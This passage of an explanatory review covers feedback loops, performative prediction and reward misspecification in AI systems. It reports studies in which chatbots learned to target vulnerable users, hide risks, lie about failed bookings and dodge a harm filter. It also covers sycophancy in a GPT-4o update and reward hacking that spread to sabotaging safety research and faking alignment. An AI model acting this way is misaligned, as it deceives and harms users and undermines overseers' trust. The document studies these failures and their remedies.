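In most of these cases the chatbot exploited a bad rating system without changing its later inputs. The closest match to self-caused shift was a setting in which users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, so more users went ahead and were in a better mood for the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

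In another version of the drugs-and-temptation setting, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their bad habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), it scored the same as before training.

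Adding ordinary safety examples improved the test scores but did little to stop this kind of encouragement, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also tried using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but the booking chatbot switched from lying about failed bookings to talking users out of their trips, which the filter didn't catch. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

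Larger models are not reliably safer. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three settings adapted from the earlier study. Half the users in each setting would reward harmful answers. Larger models exploited these users less when the chatbot acted as a therapist, but more when it acted as a general assistant giving advice or discussing politics.

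Adding the therapist's role to the advice setting removed the link between model size and exploitation, so the role seems to have made larger models more careful. Without the role, larger models were better at noticing which users wanted validation. Most safety benchmarks did not predict how a model would behave after training, and its answers before training were little help either. A developer would therefore have to watch for exploitation during training, in the setting where people will use the model.

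Training on simulated audiences has produced similar results in advertising and politics. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models on the preferences of simulated customers, voters and social media users. In nine out of ten comparisons, the trained models produced more of some kind of harmful content, such as misleading product claims. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% in one case but fell in another.

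### What real users reward

Simulated users can be a poor guide to real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that models are more sycophantic than the people they talk to, but less sycophantic than simulated users. Experiments that rely on simulated users may exaggerate how readily people go along with a chatbot. But when El and Zou showed real people pairs of product descriptions, participants preferred the trained model's version 56% of the time, so what the model had learned from simulated customers carried over to some extent.

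Meta has trained a chatbot on the reactions of real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a model that predicts whether a reply will receive a heart emoji. They combined its predictions with scores for helpfulness and safety to form the reward, then compared three versions of the chatbot in a live test with at least a million prompts per version.

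| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye when users weren't leaving, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is a fairly harmless example of a system steering conversations towards moments that earn a reward. Hearts remained rare, rising from about 0.10% of replies to 0.13%, and the test did not measure whether users changed.

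Han and colleagues also recommend using predicted hearts, together with other checks, to decide whether to release a new version. That makes the company's release process an outer loop, somewhat like population-based training. They mention retention (whether users keep coming back) as a signal to explore in future. Even if every version learned only from single replies, a company that repeatedly kept the version with the best retention could select one that makes its users more dependent on it. Han and colleagues did not test for this, but the unit tests suggest it is worth checking.

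Anthropic's data suggest that users sometimes approve of conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to look for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received more thumbs up than average.

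Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief also got above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that did not reflect their values, often because they already regretted what they had done. A user who notices the harm can report it with a thumbs down, but someone who now believes a conspiracy theory is more likely to be grateful.

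Among rated conversations, such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues say that new models may have changed who uses Claude, who leaves ratings and how people behave, but they cannot separate these effects from other causes. They also tested a preference model, which developers use to score answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite harmful responses. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common harmful responses were, so the preference model was safer than raw ratings but did not correct the problem.

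Rewarding long conversations might be worse. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied people who had exchanged as many as tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. After either the person or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on for more than twice as long as it otherwise did. When a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest of the conversation was over 50% longer. These are correlations, and people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn it romantic. But training a chatbot to keep people talking would give it an incentive to turn conversations romantic.

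### Why the usual remedies lose their footing

Limiting where and with whom a system is used works well for IDx-DR, because reading a photograph of one patient's retina does not change the next patient's eyes. But a news recommender approved for adults in one country can stay within such a limit while its recommendations narrow its audience to a single type of reader. A limit on the recommender also has to cover its influence on readers, for instance by restricting which of their reactions it may learn from.

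If a recommender has made its readers easier to predict, its confidence will rise, and a shift detector that relies on confidence will raise fewer alarms as the shift gets larger. A detector based on distance from the original data could still detect the change, unless the developers keep updating its baseline with recent data, but it could not show whether the recommender or something else had caused the change. To find out, a company could keep some randomly chosen users on a version without personal recommendations and compare them with the other users after several months.

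Recognising a problem may not stop it. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical trials, rewarding them for increasing a simulated juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. Against a sceptical juror, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The researchers then taught the models to tell invented evidence from real evidence. The models learned to do this almost perfectly, but they used misleading and coercive tactics about as often as before.

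Broader training was effective against proxy goals in the mazes because the developers chose where to put the cheese and the mouse could not move it. When a system influences people, however, the situations it will meet depend partly on what it has learned to do. Developers could add simulated users whose opinions change during a long conversation. But a learner that gets credit for the whole conversation can also learn that changing people's opinions increases its reward, so more realistic training might reveal an incentive that simpler training had hidden. The added realism would help only if the reward distinguished between good and bad ways to change someone's mind.

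Before rewarding models for persuading a juror, Wei and colleagues trained some of them on 614 transcripts that contained only honest tactics. This initially reduced misconduct by up to 45%, but most of the benefit wore off as the models continued to earn rewards for changing the juror's mind. Repairing the objective, by subtracting a penalty for bad tactics from the reward, worked better, though it made the models somewhat less persuasive. Retraining on recent data would not by itself restore the original conditions, because the new data would come from people the system had already influenced.

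## Can retraining keep up with a shift the system itself causes?

Companies usually deal with a distribution shift by retraining the model on recent data and deploying the new version. If the old model helped to cause the shift, the new one will cause another, and the company will have to retrain again. This cycle can converge, oscillate or diverge. Even if it converges, the resulting model may be poor.

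In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) developed a mathematical theory of this cycle. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) describe a navigation app that sends so many concertgoers home by the fastest route that the route jams.

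### A stable model need not be the best one

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Deploying the model produces a data distribution D(θ), which may differ for every θ. There are then two things a developer could look for:

- A **performatively stable** model θ_S has the lowest average loss that any model could achieve on D(θ_S), the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
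- A **performatively optimal** model θ_O has the lowest average loss when each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce, so θ_O on D(θ_O) does at least as well as any other θ on D(θ).

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin comes up heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each 10-point increase in the forecast raises the chance of heads by 2 points.

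| Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% (optimal) | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable forecast is exactly right. The optimal one is about seven points too high, but it has a lower error because it makes the coin more predictable. The recommender that made its readers easier to predict improved its score in the same way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call this steering and distinguish it from learning, which means fitting the data as they are. "Optimal" here means only that the loss is lowest, and people may be worse off under an optimal model than under a stable one.

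A developer can check whether a model is stable by deploying it, collecting data and seeing whether retraining changes it. Checking whether a model is optimal is much harder, because the data don't show how people would have responded to other models. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) analyses one way to search for an optimal model, which is to experiment on people by deploying two slightly different versions to two halves of a population and comparing the results.

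Stability also has a drawback. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never count against it. A bank whose high interest rates cause the defaults it predicted will find its forecasts confirmed.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

S < C / M

- S is the **sensitivity** of the data to the model. If the parameters change by one unit, the data distribution moves by at most S. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
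- C is the **strong convexity** of the loss, a lower limit on how sharply it curves upwards around its minimum. In a steep bowl, a small push barely moves the lowest point, so a high C keeps the best parameters from changing much when the data do.
- M is the **smoothness** of the loss, an upper limit on how much its slope changes when a data point or a parameter moves by one unit. A low M means that a given shift in the data pushes the parameters less.

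Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most S·M/C. For the coin, S is 0.2 and C equals M, so each round removes four-fifths of the remaining distance. A developer who starts with a forecast of 70% and retrains will get 74%, then 74.8%, then 74.96%.

The theory also limits how far apart the stable and optimal models can be, and the limit shrinks as S falls or C rises. So if a model has little influence on its data, a company that retrains it until it stops changing will also end up close to the optimum.

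Without the condition, retraining can fail completely. Suppose an event happens only if its forecast probability is below one half. A developer who retrains on the latest data will forecast 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever, and no stable model exists. Institutions create similar jumps in outcomes when they act on a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin schools, where pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff can get extra help, and their actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

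A better algorithm won't always make a stable model easy to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that once S·M/C is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which computer scientists don't expect to be possible efficiently. This is true even when the loss is squared error and the shift is a linear function of the parameters.

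Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by using a mixture of models. A developer can keep all the data collected so far, retrain on all of it each round, and pick one of the successive models at random for each prediction. For suitable losses, this mixture becomes stable no matter how strongly the models influence the data, meaning that no single model would have fitted the mixture's data better on average. In the example with the threshold at one half, the forecasts approach one half, which is also the optimum. But some parents might object to a school choosing at random which model assesses each pupil, as this method requires.

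### A signal that the model does not control

The classic condition for retraining to converge applies only when the model has a weak influence on outcomes, but a platform's ranking may affect what people click on more than anything else does. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can converge even when the model's influence is strong, as long as part of the outcome does not depend on the model.

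Hardt's example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. It gives more prominence to videos with high predictions, so people watch them for longer. Let q be the signal, a measure of what the video earns by itself, perhaps because it is good, and let f_t be the platform's prediction in round t. The average watch time is

a·q + b·f_t

where a is the strength of the signal and b is the model's influence. The platform retrains by minimising the squared error plus a penalty of p times the squared prediction, which discourages large predictions. For each video, it therefore looks for the number f that minimises (f − average watch time)² + p·f². The minimum is at

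f_{t+1} = (a·q + b·f_t) / (1 + p)

The model may also change which videos people see most. That doesn't affect the result, because the best prediction for each video is the same however often it appears, as long as it still appears sometimes.

If the predictions settle, they settle at a·q / (1 + p − b), and each round multiplies the remaining error by b / (1 + p). Take a video with a signal of 10 minutes, set a to 1 and start from a prediction of zero.

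| Influence b | Penalty p | First five predictions (minutes) | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0, 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | Grows without limit |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0, 5, 8.75, 11.6, 13.7 | 20 |

With an influence of 0.5, the error halves each round and the prediction approaches twice the signal. With an influence of 1.5 and no penalty, each prediction raises watch time by more than the predicted amount, so the next prediction has to be higher. Adding a penalty of 1 to the second case makes the error shrink by a quarter each round, and the prediction again approaches twice the signal.

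Developers normally use such a penalty to stop a model from fitting noise in its training data, but here it weakens the feedback. It also changes the training objective, so the remedy is no longer purely environment-side under the definitions used here.

The penalty makes predictions less accurate. Without it, at an influence of 0.5, the platform ends up predicting 20 minutes, and people watch for 20. In the last row, it also predicts 20, but people watch for 40. The unpenalised problem has a stable prediction at an influence of 1.5, but it is minus 20 minutes, and retraining moves away from it. Losing that prediction does no harm, because watch time can't be negative. However, Anagnostides and colleagues warn that forcing convergence with a stronger penalty can remove meaningful equilibria.

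Retraining still preserves the ranking. A second video with a signal of 5 minutes would end up with a prediction of 10, so the better video stays on top. The ranking may be all a video platform needs, but a bank that sets interest rates needs accurate predictions. If only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that the ranking then converges for any positive influence, however large, although it converges more slowly as the influence grows.

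The platform can also calculate how strongly it affects its own data. In the last row, the prediction rises by 5 and then by 3.75, a ratio of 0.75. Multiplying this ratio by 1 + p gives the influence, 1.5, and further algebra gives the signal, 10 minutes. This works only if neither the influence nor the signal has changed in the meantime.

Hardt suggests that if clicks depend 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on the item's quality, retraining will still settle on quality eventually. The recursion gives the same result, but with an influence of 0.9 and no penalty, a tenth of the original error remains after 22 rounds. With monthly retraining, that would take nearly two years, assuming quality stayed constant.

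The ranking is also less reliable if the model influences some items more than others. Suppose video A has a signal of 10 minutes and an influence of 0.2, while video B has a signal of 8 minutes and an influence of 0.5. Without a penalty, A settles at 12.5 minutes and B at 16, so the worse video ranks higher. Hardt's extension to varying influence allows for such reversals. They seem likely in practice, since some videos surely gain more from a prominent position.

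### When the world is changing too

A company's data also change for reasons that have nothing to do with its model, such as a recession or a new law. Lee and Zrnic treat the data in each round as a mixture. A share w comes from an outside distribution that the model can't affect, and the rest responds to the model. Retraining then needs only a weaker condition:

S < C / ((1 − w)·M)

Here w is the smallest share of data from outside in any round. If at least half the data always come from outside, the responsive part can be twice as sensitive as before.

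However, the stable model now moves whenever the outside distribution or its share changes, and each new model fits the previous round's data. Lee and Zrnic measure the effect as regret, the total extra loss compared with using the stable model in every round. Their upper limit on regret grows with the total distance the stable model moves.

An experiment tested this with records of 30,000 credit-card customers. One simulated group changed whatever details it could to get a better credit score, and another ignored the model. When the second group's average characteristics changed at random each round, regret was lower if that group's share of the data shrank quickly, but when they stayed fixed, regret was lower if its share stayed large. An outside influence therefore helps retraining if it is stable and hurts if it changes at random, so a bank can't predict how well retraining will work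 just from knowing that its model causes only part of the shift.

### When the model changes the signal

A signal that doesn't depend on the model isn't necessarily a good one. If people watch a video because it is hard to stop watching, the model will learn that too when it is retrained. The signal may also not be independent. Recommendations may change viewers' tastes, as in the simulated news service. If the new tastes outlast the ranking that created them, the extra watch time will look like part of q, and retraining will preserve it.

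*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated retraining when users' preferences change along with the model. In each round, a model generates images, simulated users choose the ones they prefer, and the next model trains on their choices. The users' preferences then drift towards whatever the new model produces. If the model trains only on the chosen images, any category with a large enough head start in both the model's output and the users' preferences eventually takes over completely.

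In one experiment with ten categories of image, the users began with a preference for aeroplanes. Over 20 rounds, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the model's output to more than 95%. When the users began with a preference for cats, cats took over instead. The experiment shows how selection can make a preferred category take up nearly all of a model's output. It is weaker evidence about changing tastes than it seems, because users with a permanent preference for aeroplanes would presumably have pushed the model the same way.

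When 90% of each round's training images came from an outside collection with equal numbers in every category, the output stayed close to evenly split across categories, whichever preference the users began with. Wei, Xie and colleagues prove that with enough outside data, there is always a single equilibrium that doesn't depend on the starting point.

The choice of outside data can matter as much as the amount. The researchers wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output, and assumed that images of these categories were expensive to collect.

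| Outside images | Share of training data | Cost | Did all four keep 8%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers in every category | 50% | 41,000 | No |
| Equal numbers in every category | 80% | 65,600 | Yes |
| Chosen to protect the four | 33% | 44,043 | Yes |

The developer decides which categories to protect, so the equilibrium partly reflects the developer's view of what people should see. Retraining can't settle what the objective should be when a system changes its users' preferences.

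### Language models that learn from their own text

Language models produce a great deal of text, and some of it ends up in the training data of later models. This can lead to model collapse, a decline in quality as successive models train on the output of earlier ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to the danger. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), researchers have seen model collapse in models of images, computer code and language, and a language model's text can stay fluent while becoming less factually accurate.

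Rare material is especially easy to lose when models train on other models' output. Suppose a fact appears in one document out of 10,000 and a model generates 10,000 documents for its successor. Even if each generated document has the same 1-in-10,000 chance of containing the fact, there is a 37% chance that none of them will. In that case the successor can't learn the fact from those documents, and neither can any later model without new outside data.

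Hardt treats human text as the stable signal in this loop. If a fraction m of each round's training text comes from the previous model and the rest is fresh human text, perfect training multiplies the model's error by m each round. Even with 90% model-written text, the error halves in about seven rounds.

Developers often add new data to their old data instead of replacing it, which slows the correction. If human text makes up 10% of each addition, halving the remaining error eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. The delay matters only if the initial collection was unrepresentative, because a model that starts with good human data has no initial error to correct.

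These calculations assume unlimited data and perfect training. Under those assumptions, a model trained only on its own text stays the same. The formula therefore describes how human text corrects an old error but leaves out the sampling errors that make rare facts disappear.

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) cites a result that a model's error can stay within a fixed limit if developers keep the real data while adding model-written data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse is inevitable when models train only on generated data. It also reports that a high enough proportion of real data keeps training stable, and that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse.

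*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the most pessimistic result, in which generated data making up as little as 0.1% of the total can stop a model from improving further. This is compatible with the reassuring results, because a model's error can stay within a limit and still stop falling as the developer adds more data. A developer who only wants to avoid a decline can therefore tolerate more generated data than one who is counting on further progress.

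An average score can also hide the damage. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* reports that training the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on accumulated model-written data improved the mathematical skills it was already good at and worsened its weaker ones. Developers would need to test each skill separately to notice the decline.

Developers also have to recognise human text to keep enough of it in the mix. *SynthSentry* points out that the earlier studies of collapse offer no way to judge an unlabelled collection of text. Even text that a person wrote may no longer be independent of the models. Wei, Xie and colleagues cite evidence that AI writing assistants change the tone, vocabulary and meaning of what people write, and can shift their opinions about the subject. Text from before chatbots became common avoids that influence, but it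 contains nothing about what has happened since.

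## When must the objective itself be repaired?

Fresh data from outside can correct many errors, but they can't correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. A change of environment will usually fall short in three cases:

1. The training objective rewards the failure in ordinary training situations. The system then misbehaves in familiar conditions too, so keeping it in those conditions doesn't help.
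2. The reward is right in ordinary situations but wrong in the rare ones that broader training would add. Adding them would teach the system to do the wrong thing there.
3. The system can earn more by changing its environment, including what its users want. Whatever conditions the developers set up, the system has a reason to alter them.

### A chatbot rewarded for pleasing its users

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

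OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

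The model had learned to please ChatGPT users and kept pleasing them, so the failure did not depend on unfamiliar conditions. The small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. OpenAI's other tests generally looked good too, but none of its launch tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

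Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the model's environment by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. The next day OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Restoring it undid the effects of the faulty reward, but OpenAI still had to find a better reward.

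### Cheating that spreads to other misconduct

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model can make a program exit before any tests run, so that no failures are recorded. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught an Anthropic model about such tricks and trained it on coding tasks where they worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned, although earning the reward did not require any of this.

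Three repairs worked:

- They stopped the model from cheating in the first place.
- They extended its safety training beyond ordinary chat.
- They told it during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated almost every time, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%.

The last of these is called inoculation prompting. One explanation for why it works is that models learn to associate cheating with bad character during their original training on human text. A model that learns to cheat against instructions may then come to act like a character who breaks rules, whereas a model that has permission to cheat is only following instructions.

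Later experiments have had mixed results on how readily cheating leads to broader misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in general. Closing the loopholes prevented this, and models that learned to cheat with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

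Training that teaches a model to cheat can lead to other misconduct, but doesn't always. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, got four open models to cheat consistently, but found that other misconduct followed only sometimes. In one run, a model framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 65% of trials, while others changed little. Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on diverse hackable tasks and reported reward hacking without egregious misalignment.

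These repairs are hard to classify as one kind of remedy or the other. Closing a loophole in the tests repairs the objective, because the tests determine what earns reward, even though it looks like an edit to the environment. Inoculation prompting leaves the reward unchanged and adds a sentence to the input, so it is an environment-side remedy on the definitions used here. Yet it changes what the model learns to pursue, by making the request match the reward. The model is rewarded for passing the tests by any means, and the prompt now tells it to do so.

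In some experiments, inoculation has even reduced the cheating itself when the training instruction is absent. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two small models cheated almost 100% of the time with the instruction and hardly ever without it. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a small model trained only on cheating solutions cheated less and solved more problems correctly if its training prompts had asked for cheating. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse.

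The first case therefore has an exception, because developers can sometimes keep a reward that favours a failure if they can name the failure and ask for it during training. Anthropic used this method to train Claude Opus 4.6. But developers can't name a failure they haven't noticed, and OpenAI's launch tests didn't cover sycophancy.

### Correcting the reward and retraining

The most direct repair is to change what earns reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's answers less than further training does. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore did the following:

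1. It collected conversations representative of those in ChatGPT.
2. It had the model respond to them.
3. It gave each response a score for sycophancy.
4. It used the score as a reward signal in training.

On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The results from real users are more convincing, because a model can learn to satisfy the grader on a fixed test, but they still depend on how OpenAI defines and recognises sycophancy.

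The same document describes a repair for rare situations in which an ordinary reward goes wrong. When a browsing tool failed, earlier models sometimes made up the information they should have looked up. A grader that checks only whether an answer looks complete does little harm while the tools work, but it rewards made-up answers when they break. Training a model on more broken tools with that grader could make it better at making up convincing answers.

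OpenAI changed both the situations and the reward when training GPT-5's reasoning model. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

| Test | Deceptive responses, o3 (earlier model) | Deceptive responses, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

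Many developers learn the reward itself from people's choices between pairs of examples. The usual method assumes that the probability of preferring A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards in each example. The developer looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. If people choose by some other rule, the result can be wrong even though every rater is honest. For example, when comparing two short clips of a car, a rater might prefer the one with better driving, even though the car in the other clip collected more points.

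Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried changing how raters choose. Showing raters the totals or training them to apply the assumed rule brought their choices close to that rule. But showing the totals isn't practical because it requires already knowing the reward. Rewording the question helped only in some settings, and raters trained in one task didn't always apply the rule in another. These interventions changed the raters' situation to repair the model's objective, but they wouldn't help with raters who understand the question and prefer flattery.

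### Treating the written reward as evidence

Developers can't correct a reward for situations they haven't thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a system should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence about the true reward, and rely on it only as far as the training environment tested it.

Let w̃ be the written reward, w a candidate for the true reward and M the training environment. By Bayes' rule,

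P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M) · P(w)

P(w) is the system's initial belief about w. The other term is the probability that a designer whose true reward is w would have written w̃:

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β · V_w(w̃, M))

V_w(w̃, M) is the score, under the true reward w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M. The number β represents the designer's skill, so a designer with a high β rarely writes a reward that works badly in M.

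Suppose the designer of a delivery robot has to choose between two written rewards. In the training environment, one makes the robot go round four squares of dirt and the other makes it cross them, and the routes are otherwise equally good. The designer chooses the first. If each square of dirt really loses the robot a point and β is 1, a designer would make this choice with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%. If each square really earned a point, the probability would be 2%. A robot that initially gave these two possibilities equal probability should now assign a 98% probability to dirt being bad.

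The written reward also gives lava a value of zero, because the designer never thought about lava. The training environment had no lava, so this value didn't affect the robot's behaviour there. A designer would have been just as likely to write zero whether lava is harmless or disastrous, so the robot's belief about lava doesn't change.

Later the robot finds a shortcut that saves 2 points but crosses one square of lava. If the robot assigns a 10% chance to lava costing 10 points, the shortcut still gains 1 point on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst reward it considers plausible. Under that reward, the shortcut loses 8 points, so the robot goes around the lava. In their simulations, robots that planned this way entered the lava much less often than robots that took the written reward literally.

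The robot must be able to tell lava from ordinary ground, and it may avoid a harmless carpet for the same reason it avoids lava. The method also assumes that the written reward produces good behaviour in training. If OpenAI had applied the method to the GPT-4o update, it would have treated ordinary users' approval as good evidence of what OpenAI wanted.

### Giving no credit for changing the user

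A system that gains by changing its users needs a different repair. Context swapping tries to hide that gain from the learner, while a path-specific objective removes it from the score. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) set out the idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. For a news recommender, it works roughly as follows:

1. The developers draw a diagram of how a recommendation leads to clicks. One path runs directly from the story to the click, and another runs through the reader's preferences.
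2. They choose a baseline, such as a simple recommender that they consider harmless, and estimate how preferences would develop under it.
3. They train the recommender on the clicks it would get if preferences developed in that way, whatever it actually recommends.

Another approach credits the recommender for all its clicks but subtracts a penalty for the change it causes in users' preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed a version of this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They used records of past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences before it was deployed, then penalised changes that went too far from a baseline they considered safe. With simulated users, this avoided manipulative recommendations while still getting clicks.

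Suppose a reader has a 40% chance of clicking on a careful report and a 30% chance of clicking on an outrageous story. Seeing one outrageous story raises the chance of clicking on another to 60%. The recommender shows two stories, and the penalty equals the rise in the reader's taste for outrage.

| Stories shown | Expected clicks | Path-specific score | Clicks minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful reports | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
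| Two outrageous stories | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both repairs reverse the recommender's choice here, but they don't always lead to the same choice. If the reader already preferred outrage, the path-specific recommender would show it for the immediate clicks and change the reader's taste as a side effect. A large enough penalty would prevent that.

Both depend on the baseline. The developers have to estimate it, because nobody can observe how a reader's interests would have developed without the recommender. They also have to decide which effects should count. For example, a mathematics tutor that got no credit for changing what its pupils enjoy would have no incentive to interest them in the subject.

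### Whose judgement counts when preferences change?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that better estimation would not remove this difficulty. In one of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Some time later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food, so the assistant cannot satisfy both her earlier and later preferences.

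In another example, an assistant can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob would rate the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. If the assistant maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, it would choose to expose him, because the first two exposures cancel out and a third brings the total to +100. Bob ends up satisfied, but as a believer, which he didn't originally want to be.

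Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that the assistant could have:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It pays to make the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The person gets stuck with old views, or becomes unhappy pursuing an old goal |
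| Natural-shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the system | The system can't help people improve on that, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not change how it develops | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan |
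| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designers pick | Someone has to pick it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

They classify both the path-specific objective and the earlier work on preference shifts as natural-shifts reward. The last objective permits only plans that all of a person's possible selves would rate at least as highly as having no system. It then picks one that no other permitted plan clearly beats. Bob's two selves disagree so strongly that only inaction is permitted.

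Changing how far ahead the system looks isn't enough either. Clickbait is rewarded only over a short period, because users lose trust in a service that disappoints them, while converting Bob is rewarded only over a longer one. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the failed update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could discourage flattery that people come to resent, but it could also reward a chatbot for making people easier to please.

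Bob's case is artificial and its outcome depends on the numbers, but one clear failure is enough to show that an objective isn't safe everywhere. The case doesn't show how often real systems would face such a choice.

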